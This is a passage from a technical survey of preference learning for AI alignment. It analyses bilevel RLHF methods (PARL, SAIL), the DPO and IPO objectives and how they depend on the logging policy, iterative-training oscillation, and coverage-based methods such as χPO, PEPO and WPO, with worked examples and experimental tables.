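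The omission does no harm when the reward model is correctly specified and coverage is good, but it can do great harm when the model is misspecified. In the earlier example, short, medium and long answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model can only multiply an answer's length by a slope. Suppose $\beta=0.2$, the reference policy stays fixed, and each round fits the slope to unlimited comparisons of the newest policy's answers. Over three rounds, the fitted slope goes from 0.35 to −0.45 to 0.91, and the true average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.41, then 0.10, then 0.05.

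Choosing the slope with the joint objective gives a slope of 0.065 and a true average reward of 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.515 that any slope can reach. Steeper slopes score worse on the joint objective because each leads to a policy whose answers it predicts badly. Practical methods can also reduce the swings by pooling old and new comparisons or training less in each round.

### The gradient of the joint objective

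To improve the reward by gradient ascent, a developer needs to know how $G$ changes with $\phi$. The reward parameters affect both the log-likelihood and the probability of each pair of trajectories, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\phi G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\phi\sum_h\big(\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a_h\mid s_h)+\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a'_h\mid s'_h)\big)\Big]$$

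The first term is the usual likelihood gradient, the only term iterative RLHF uses. The second describes how a change in the reward alters the data. It contains only action probabilities because neither the environment's transitions nor people's choices between two given trajectories depend on $\phi$.

The second term requires the effect of the reward on the best policy. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}=\nabla_\phi\theta^*\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}$. At the best policy $\nabla_\theta V=0$, and this must remain true as $\phi$ changes. Differentiating the condition gives

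$$\nabla_\phi\theta^*=-\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}$$

In the tax example both second derivatives are −1, so the formula gives −1, which means hours fall one for one with the tax rate. The full gradient of revenue is $(1-t)-t$, where $1-t$ is the direct gain from a higher rate and $-t$ is the loss from shorter hours.

The Hessian matrix $\nabla^2_\theta V$ has a row and a column for every policy parameter. For a language model with a billion parameters, it would have $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert.

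### The algorithm and its guarantee

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, has two nested loops. For each setting of the reward, the inner loop takes several policy-gradient steps. The outer loop then computes the gradient above, using the resulting policy in place of the exact best one, and updates the reward. In the proof, the inner loop takes one step in the first round, two in the second, and so on, so 100 rounds require 5,050 policy updates.

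The theorem bounds the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds:

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\lVert\nabla_\phi G(\phi_i)\big\rVert^2\le\frac{C}{T}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the starting point, the step sizes and the smoothness of the problem. Reducing the typical gradient by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many rounds. A small gradient means small changes to the reward would barely affect the objective. The reward may still be at a poor local optimum, and the theorem doesn't bound the quality of the policy.

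The proof also assumes that the algorithm can query the exact first and second derivatives. The paper describes the result as a sample complexity bound, but the bound counts rounds and does not include the data needed to estimate those derivatives.

The strongest assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires the squared policy gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the policy's value and the best value, so training can't stall at a bad policy. The proof also assumes a unique best policy and a Hessian with no eigenvalues near zero.

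### The robot experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. Their main comparison covers a two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite and two Meta-World robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. The preferences came from simulated teachers, programs that compared trajectories using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added.

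One baseline was PEBBLE, an iterative method that does not account for the reward's effect on later data. Another combined PEBBLE with SURF, which supplements the labelled comparisons with unlabelled and artificially altered trajectories. An oracle trained directly on the true reward showed the best achievable result. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL earned more true reward than both baselines and approached the oracle's performance sooner. The reported saving was up to 63 per cent of the samples needed. After 500,000 steps, A-PARL's policy could open the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

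The comparison with PEBBLE is informative because the methods shared hyperparameters and the researchers measured true reward, which the joint objective doesn't contain. The comparison with SURF is weaker because the researchers limited SURF's extra data and say that more could improve it significantly. Their implementation used first-order approximations, so the experiments don't show how well the exact gradient works.

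### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

An inherent weakness of PARL's objective is that a reward can score higher by leading to a policy that produces easily predicted choices. If people choose one trajectory 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts exactly that, its average score is $0.9\log0.9+0.1\log0.1=-0.325$. If people are evenly split and the model predicts that too, its average score is $\log0.5=-0.693$. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the difference in score doesn't show which policy is better.

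The score can favour the worse policy because both trajectories in a pair come from the same policy. If a policy is always excellent, its trajectories are hard to rank against each other, whereas a policy that mixes good and bad behaviour produces pairs that are easy to rank.

Suppose a prompt has many good answers and many bad ones. People prefer a good answer to a bad one 90 per cent of the time and are evenly split between two good answers or two bad ones. The true reward gap between good and bad answers is therefore $\log9\approx2.20$. The reward model can represent any gap, the reference policy gives good and bad answers equally often, and the lower level has a KL penalty with $\beta=1$.

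| Reward gap in the model | Share of good answers | Pairs with one good and one bad answer | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 37.5% | −0.582 |
| 2.20 (true) | 90% | 18% | −0.627 |
| 3.00 | 95% | 9% | −0.662 |

The joint objective is highest at a gap of 1.10, half the true value, and the resulting policy gives bad answers 25 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. At the true gap, the likelihood term of the gradient is zero, but the term for the changing data is −0.053, which pushes the gap down. Ordinary iterative RLHF would find the true gap in one round, given enough comparisons.

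Without a KL penalty, as in PARL's own lower level, the best policy gives only good answers if the gap is positive and only bad ones if it is negative. Every pair then contains two answers of the same kind, so people are evenly split. If the model scores all answers of the same kind equally, the objective is −0.693 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

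A policy gains little from seeking easier pairs when raters almost always choose the better option, because a correct reward can already predict nearly every choice. This may help explain why the incentive to seek them didn't prevent good results with simulated teachers. PARL's general framework also allows a penalty on the reward parameters and a different upper objective, such as a robot's energy use. A developer could choose the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent as that objective, since it doesn't improve merely because the policy's own answers differ more in quality.

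Another remedy would be to keep the likelihood but subtract the score a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same pairs. The remainder measures only prediction error, which is zero for the true reward under any policy. Estimating this error would require knowing how consistently people choose, for instance by asking several people about each pair.

### SAIL: one level instead of two

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the inverse Hessian for language models. They rely on an identity, which the next section explains, that expresses a reward in terms of the best KL-penalised policy for it. Substituting this expression into the upper problem removes the lower one:

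$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

The prompt is omitted for brevity, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser of each pair. The gradient again has two parts. One is the usual DPO gradient, calculated on the policy's own answers. The other accounts for the changing answers and needs only first derivatives:

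$$T_1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\,F_\theta(y_w,y_l)\Big]$$

Ding and colleagues argue that $T_1$ helps because it makes the two answers as diverse as possible and so encourages exploration. Diversity can expose a reward model's errors, but $T_1$ favours pairs whose outcome the policy already predicts well. The exploration method of Asghari and colleagues, described earlier, instead selects pairs on which variants of the reward model disagree.

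The example of good and bad answers also tests SAIL, because SAIL's objective in that example is identical to the one in the table. The policy that maximises this objective gives good answers 75 per cent of the time. This conflicts with Ding and colleagues' description of their procedure as converging to the ground truth.

SAIL can also replace new human labels with preferences implied by the policy's own probabilities. If all the labels came from the policy, the objective would reward only confidence. For example, raising an implied preference from 60 to 90 per cent would improve the score from −0.673 to −0.325 without adding any information about human preferences. Ding and colleagues therefore mix these labels with preferences from the original data.

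The three versions tested differ in the source of the extra training pairs. The win rates below are against the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback data set, with a language model as judge. The extra training time was measured on a smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B.

| Method | Extra answers from | Extra labels from | Phi-3 (3.8B) win rate | Llama 3 (8B) win rate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
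| DPO | None | None | 34.2% | 39.1% | None |
| SAIL-DDP | Data set | Policy | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| SAIL-DPP | Policy | Policy | 46.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| SAIL-DPR | Policy | Reward model | 42.3% | 47.2% | 189% |

The two versions that generate new answers beat DPO on both models. The differences were smaller on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with scores out of 10. SAIL-DPP scored 0.11 points higher than DPO for Phi-3 and 0.28 points higher for Llama 3.

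SAIL-DDP, which relabels old answers, shows the risk of rewarding confidence. On Llama 3, it widened the average implied reward gap between winning and losing answers from 3.32 to 4.30, but its win rate was lower than DPO's. Ding and colleagues suspect overfitting. On Phi-3, however, both the gap and the win rate rose.

These results don't show how much the joint formulation contributes. DPO trained only on stored answers, so the gains may come mostly from training on newly generated ones. Iterative DPO, which also trains on new answers, would have been a closer comparison, but it was not a main baseline because of the compute it requires. The derivation gives $T_1$ a coefficient of 1, whereas the best settings used 0.2 or 0.3. For SAIL-DPP, coefficients above 0.4 could make training unstable.

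### Convergence without second derivatives

Other researchers kept both levels but replaced the inverse Hessian with a comparison of two policies. Let $f(\phi,\pi)$ be the upper objective when policy $\pi$ supplies the data. One policy, $\pi^*$, maximises the lower objective $V$. The other, $\pi_w$, maximises $V+wf$ for a small number $w$. The gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla_\phi f(\phi,\pi_w)+\frac{\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\pi_w)-\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\pi^*)}{w}$$

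In the tax example with $t=0.2$ and $w=0.1$, the ordinary worker chooses 0.80 hours and a worker who also cares slightly about tax revenue chooses 0.82. The formula gives $0.82+(-0.82+0.80)/0.1=0.62$, close to the true gradient of 0.60. A smaller $w$ would reduce the gap between these values but amplify measurement noise. If each measurement of hours had an independent error of 0.01, dividing the difference between the two measurements by 0.1 would produce an error of about 0.14.

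Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, applied this approach to RLHF with neural networks and proved convergence to the global optimum, apart from errors due to the networks' limited accuracy. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the upper objective has no flat points except at its optimum. They also score a reward by the probability it gives to each actual choice, rather than by the logarithm of that probability. If people prefer one answer 90 per cent of the time, this score is highest for a prediction of 100 per cent, so even its global optimum can be overconfident.

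*On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed, using a PL condition that holds uniformly over the problem. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) then removed the nested loops. Its algorithm updates the reward, the policies and the value estimates together, with the reward changing most slowly, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how precisely to solve each lower problem.

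Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues also dispute the PL condition, which they say fails for common kinds of policy unless the lower problem has a bonus for random actions. A fixed bonus changes the problem being solved, so one version of their algorithm gradually removes it. They tested the method by training a small language model to write happy tweets with PARL's likelihood objective, and they report that it found a substantially better solution than comparable methods.

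*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) gives a counterexample to the uniform PL condition, in which the policy is smooth and gives every action some probability, yet training can stall at a suboptimal point. The paper's own proof uses a KL penalty strong enough to guarantee a unique best policy within a neighbourhood of the reference policy, and shows that training probably stays in that neighbourhood. It controls noise by evaluating both policies on the same weighted trajectories, so much of the error cancels before dividing by $w$.

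The table shows how the number of samples grows as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the 2024 result, $\varepsilon$ is the squared gap to the best objective value, and in the others it is the squared gradient. The figures for $\varepsilon=0.01$ ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the rates compare.

| Result | Growth in samples | At $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Main restriction |
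|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur, Bedi and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 10 million | No flat points in the upper objective except its optimum |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds* | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million | Uniform PL condition |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, fixed bonus | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million | Finite states and actions |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, vanishing bonus | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $10^{20}$ | Finite states and actions |
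| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Strong KL penalty, finite actions |

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal's experiments were small. In a problem built to satisfy their assumptions, the error fell at about the predicted rate. On a simulated walking task, their method received more reward over five runs than an adapted version of the 2025 algorithm.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) considers lower-level problems with constraints, which most earlier analyses left out. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) returns to estimating the gradient directly. It avoids the Hessian by using a bonus for random actions, which gives the best policy a known form.

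Faster convergence doesn't address the weakness of the likelihood objective. In the example of good and bad answers, a method that converged perfectly would still reach the gap of 1.10, only sooner.

### A set of rewards instead of one

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid the loop between reward and policy by using only data collected beforehand. They look for all the rewards consistent with the data, rather than choosing the single most likely one.

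A reward is consistent with an expert's demonstrations if the expert's behaviour is nearly the best possible under it. Finding the best policy for known rewards is a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function subject to linear constraints. The conditions for the expert's behaviour to solve that program are also linear in the rewards, so the consistent rewards form a convex set that standard software can search. The method uses the ratio of how often two policies visit each state-action pair, rather than a product of action ratios over a whole trajectory.

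Each comparison adds a further linear constraint on the total rewards of the two trajectories. This requires no Bradley–Terry model, and the paper gives an example in which maximum likelihood fails but the linear program identifies the best policy. The drawback is that these constraints don't account for how often people disagree. If 75 people choose A and 25 choose B, requiring the winner of each comparison to have at least as high a reward as the loser would force the two rewards to be equal. With noisy data, the linear program therefore has to allow some violation of the constraints.

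A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy equally good. Kim and colleagues can exclude this useless reward by choosing, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one that most separates the expert from a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

Under any reward in the set, the expert falls short of the best policy by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of demonstrations. With 10 states, 4 actions and 4,000 demonstrations, this bound is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee requires adequate coverage. The method assigns a reward of zero to any action that never appears in the expert's data.

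## How does direct preference optimization depend on which policy produced the data?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises a loss that contains the probabilities of the target and reference policies but not those of the logging policy. The logging policy still matters because it determines which answers people compare and how often.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, this time with the normalising sum $Z(x)$ written out:

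$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so, as Rafailov and colleagues observed, the incomputable last term cancels. Let the margin $m_\pi$ measure how much more a policy has raised one answer than another, relative to the reference policy:

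$$m_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

The chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is then $\sigma\big(\beta\,m_{\pi^*}(y,y')\big)$. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the logged choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$$

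In the first section's example, raters chose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and the reference policy gave each answer half the time. With $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A three times as often as B, the same ratio the two-stage pipeline produced.

Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m_\pi)$, the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the wrong outcome. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

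Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, as long as a finite best fit exists. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore depends on the preference data in the same way as the reward model.

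Rafailov and colleagues intended the reference policy to be the model that wrote the answers. When that model isn't available, they fine-tune a reference on only the winning answers, which have a different distribution from the logging policy. In the earlier example with three answers, the logging policy gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they make up 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 of the winning answers. A reference fitted to the winning answers already favours what people prefer, and DPO then adds that preference again.

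### Maximising the win rate instead of the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place DPO in a wider framework that they call ΨPO. It starts from the preference probabilities and an increasing function $\Psi$ that the developer chooses:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the logging policy, and the formulas omit the prompt from here on. If $\Psi$ converts probabilities to log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the first term is the target policy's average reward minus the logging policy's. The logging policy's average reward is a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

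If $\Psi$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, the first term is the target's win rate against the logging policy. This choice gives identity preference optimization (IPO). Write $P(y\succ\mu)$ for the chance that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\mu$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big)$$

and a developer can reach it by minimising a squared loss on the logged pairs:

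$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Every pair has the same target margin, however strongly people prefer the winner, so the strength of a preference affects the result only through how often each answer wins. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, 75 records pull the margin towards $1/(2\beta)$ and 25 pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$, so it settles at $1/(4\beta)$. With more than two answers, the margins are proportional to differences in win rate against $\mu$, provided that $\mu$ drew both answers in each pair independently.

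The opponent in IPO is therefore the policy that generated the logged answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the opponent as the reference policy, which is correct only if the reference policy generated those answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses separate symbols for the two policies. If a developer uses IPO to train a small model on pairs of GPT-4's answers, the training maximises the small model's win rate against GPT-4, with a penalty for moving away from the small model's starting point.

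IPO's main attraction is that it optimizes the win rate, which can't exceed 1. If A always beats B, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO stops when A's probability reaches 0.62 for $\beta=1$ or 0.99 for $\beta=0.1$, if the reference and logging policies are uniform. Such one-sided records are common in small samples. If people prefer A 80 per cent of the time, A wins all of the first three comparisons in 51 per cent of cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because reward models underfit, so their scores stay finite. Their experiments used only three or four possible answers, so they provide weak evidence about language models.

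The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also uses the name ΨPO, but for a family of losses on the margin, $\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(\beta\,m_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$, in which $\Psi(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO and $\Psi(z)=(z-1)^2$ gives IPO. The original $\Psi$ acts on people's preference probabilities and sets the developer's goal, whereas the survey's $\Psi$ acts on the policy's own probability ratios and determines how the developer fits them to the data. The survey's formula omits the opponent, so it doesn't show that IPO's goal changes with the logging policy. The survey's $\beta$ for IPO is also twice the original's penalty weight.

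### When the source of the pairs changes the result

Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent, and C to A 60 per cent. No set of rewards fits this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry fit depends on which pairs people compare. The table shows the policy that DPO would learn from unlimited data with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference:

| Pairs compared | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
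|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| B–C and C–A | 12% | 71% | 18% |
| C–A and A–B | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| All three equally often | 43% | 33% | 25% |

Any of the three answers can rank first, depending on which pairs are compared. With only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fit predicts that A would beat C 94 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 40 per cent. This error can't be detected from the data because the fit matches both observed probabilities exactly.

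A developer doesn't have to leave out any pair for this to happen. When the logging policy draws both answers independently, the best Bradley–Terry fit $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=P(y\succ\mu)$$

for every answer $y$. The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so the fit ranks answers by their win rate against the logging policy, whether or not people follow Bradley–Terry. If the logging policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, C comes first with a win rate of 0.55, because it usually faces A. If the logging policy gives C 80 per cent of the time, B comes first with 0.71.

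At their exact optima, DPO and IPO therefore raise answers in the same order and differ only in how far they separate them. This conflicts with an experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, in which the two methods favoured different answers out of four. They attribute DPO's choice to one answer beating another 99 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally common, DPO's exact optimum would favour the same answer as IPO, so the difference probably came from the sampling or the training.

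When the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons connect all the answers, the best DPO policy doesn't depend on the logging policy, just as a correctly specified reward model doesn't, but the error from finite data still does. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80 per cent of the time. The estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.025 with 10,000 comparisons of that pair, and 0.5 with 25. DPO divides the gap by $\beta$ before turning it into odds. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of one standard deviation changes the policy's odds by a factor of 1.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 148 with 25.

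IPO depends on the logging policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data are unlimited. Suppose an excellent answer has reward 1, a good one 0 and a terrible one −5. If 90 per cent of the logged answers are terrible and the rest are split evenly between excellent and good, the excellent and good answers both win nearly all their comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, IPO then learns a policy that produces the excellent answer only 1.3 times as often as the good one. If only 10 per cent of the logged answers are terrible, the learned policy produces the excellent answer 8 times as often.

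*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this effect for IPO. If preferences between answers don't weaken as the answers get further apart in the ranking, as under Bradley–Terry, the logging policy can't change the order of the answers. But under a further condition on the preferences, logging more of the better answers widens the gaps between them in the trained policy.

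For less regular preferences, they prove that no single sampling rule always ranks the most preferred answer first, even when that answer beats every other one head to head. Suppose W beats X and Y 51 per cent of the time each, and X beats Y 99 per cent of the time. X then ranks above W because it beats Y so often, unless Y makes up less than about 2 per cent of the logged answers. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one answer beats all the others, some sampling rule ranks it first, and they note that rules favouring better answers tend to work. The developer would need to know people's preferences to choose the rule, but might be able to estimate those preferences along the way.

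### What repeated training does

Developers often run these methods in rounds, with each trained policy writing the next set of answers. Chen and colleagues model this for IPO with two settings. The first, $\alpha$, determines how closely the reference policy follows the current one. The second, $\lambda$, is the current policy's share in the answers that people compare, with the rest coming from a fixed source $\pi_0$:

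$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\mu_t)/\beta\big),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. A policy that mostly gives A makes C look best, training then favours C, and this makes B look best. For a symmetric cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and with uniform starting distributions, the policy keeps oscillating if

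$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

The three raters in the first section produce such a cycle with $a=1/6$. With a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) and only new answers ($\lambda=1$), the policy oscillates only if $\beta$ is below 0.096. Taking half the answers from the fixed source lowers this threshold to 0.048. With $\alpha=0.9$ and only new answers, the threshold rises to 0.22. If the reference fully follows the policy, the policy oscillates at any $\beta$. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges for any preferences if the penalty is strong enough. For this cycle, with a fixed reference and only new answers, their proof applies when $\beta$ is above 0.144.

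With consistent preferences, the policy instead concentrates on the top answer. At a point where the policy stops changing, the formula above becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\mu)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

A partly moving reference thus weakens the penalty in the long run. With $\alpha=0.9$, a penalty weight of 0.1 acts like one of 0.01. Chen and colleagues prove that if $\alpha=1$, the top answer's probability approaches 1. They call this collapse, but a policy that always gives people's favourite answer also has the highest win rate. Collapse is harmful if users want variety or if the favourite inferred from the comparisons is wrong.

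Their experiments used NVIDIA's HelpSteer data set, in which people scored each answer on several qualities. For each pair of answers, the researchers picked one quality at random and turned the score difference into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of four answers with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly consistent ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased oscillation in the first group and concentration in the second. These results support the theory, but the researchers didn't train a language model on the data, and picking the quality separately for each pair makes cycles more likely. Their parallel analysis of DPO also finds oscillation and concentration.

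### Coverage guarantees

Theorists measure how well logged data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

This is the average squared importance weight from earlier sections. It is 1 for the logging policy and 10,000 for a policy that always gives an answer the logging policy gave once in 10,000 times.

A method has a single-policy guarantee if it does nearly as well as any policy with a small coefficient, however badly the data cover other policies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO lacks this guarantee. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the largest coefficient among all the policies it could choose, because a rare answer that won a few comparisons by luck can look better than everything else.

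They argue that the KL penalty is too weak and add a second one, the χ² penalty, which grows with the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of its logarithm. Their method, χPO, differs only slightly from DPO. It replaces each $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the margin with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and limits the resulting difference in reward to a fixed range.

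An example shows the effect. Suppose the data suggest that one answer has a reward of 1 and all the others 0, and $\beta=0.1$:

| Answer's share under the reference policy | Share after DPO | Share after χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 72% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 0.09% |

χPO still moves strongly towards the common answer, for which there is plenty of evidence, but hardly touches the rare one. If the rare answer's reward was a fluke, DPO has made a serious mistake. If the reward was real, χPO has missed an improvement.

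Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^\star$ by at most an amount that grows as

$$V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ the range of the rewards that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the chance of failure. For rewards between 0 and 5, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, so the formula is more useful for comparing methods than for planning a data set. Choosing the best $\beta$ also requires knowing the coverage coefficient. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with $C(\pi^\star)$ instead of its square root.

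The guarantee requires Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other beats. The guarantee also assumes that the reference policy generated the logged answers. If another model generated them, χPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy rather than from the model that produced the data. An answer could then be common under the reference policy but absent from the data, and the penalty would do little to discourage it.

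### PEPO: caution without the logging policy

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. It then rescales the policies so that they are comparable, and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns.

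A comparison that a rare answer wins by luck appears in only one subset. Suppose it leads one of three policies to give that answer 69 per cent of the time, while the other two give it 0.01 per cent of the time. The minimum is 0.01 per cent, so the lucky win has almost no effect. An answer that is truly better and common enough to appear in every subset becomes more likely under all three policies, so its minimum rises too. The method thus measures uncertainty by how much the policies disagree, and the developer doesn't need to know who wrote the answers.

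Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, but only for a finite table of prompts and answers. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of prompts and linearly with the number of possible answers, so it is useless for open-ended text. The theorem also requires 51 policies for 1,000 prompts with 10 possible answers each and a 5 per cent chance of failure, while the experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters worked best with two or three.

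The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose answers come from a pool of models including GPT-4. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell significantly, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when it used enough policies. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not produce its best version. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model after its best pass, measured on the AlpacaEval 2 set of instructions. SFT+DPO adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss.

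| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead may come partly from combining several policies, which often improves predictions regardless of which policy produced the data. But Barla and colleagues found that the lead shrank in an artificial problem when the reference policy had generated the answers, as their explanation implies.

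PEPO takes more compute to use because several policies have to score every answer. To sample exactly from the combined policy, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, which takes many attempts when their probabilities differ widely. The tests above used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of model parameters, so it suits the last stage of training but not an earlier one.

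### Weighted Preference Optimization

Another approach gives more weight to logged pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's DPO loss by $\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)$, the product of the current policy's probabilities of the two answers. They justify this by imagining that the policy writes new pairs and the developer keeps only those already labeled in the data set.

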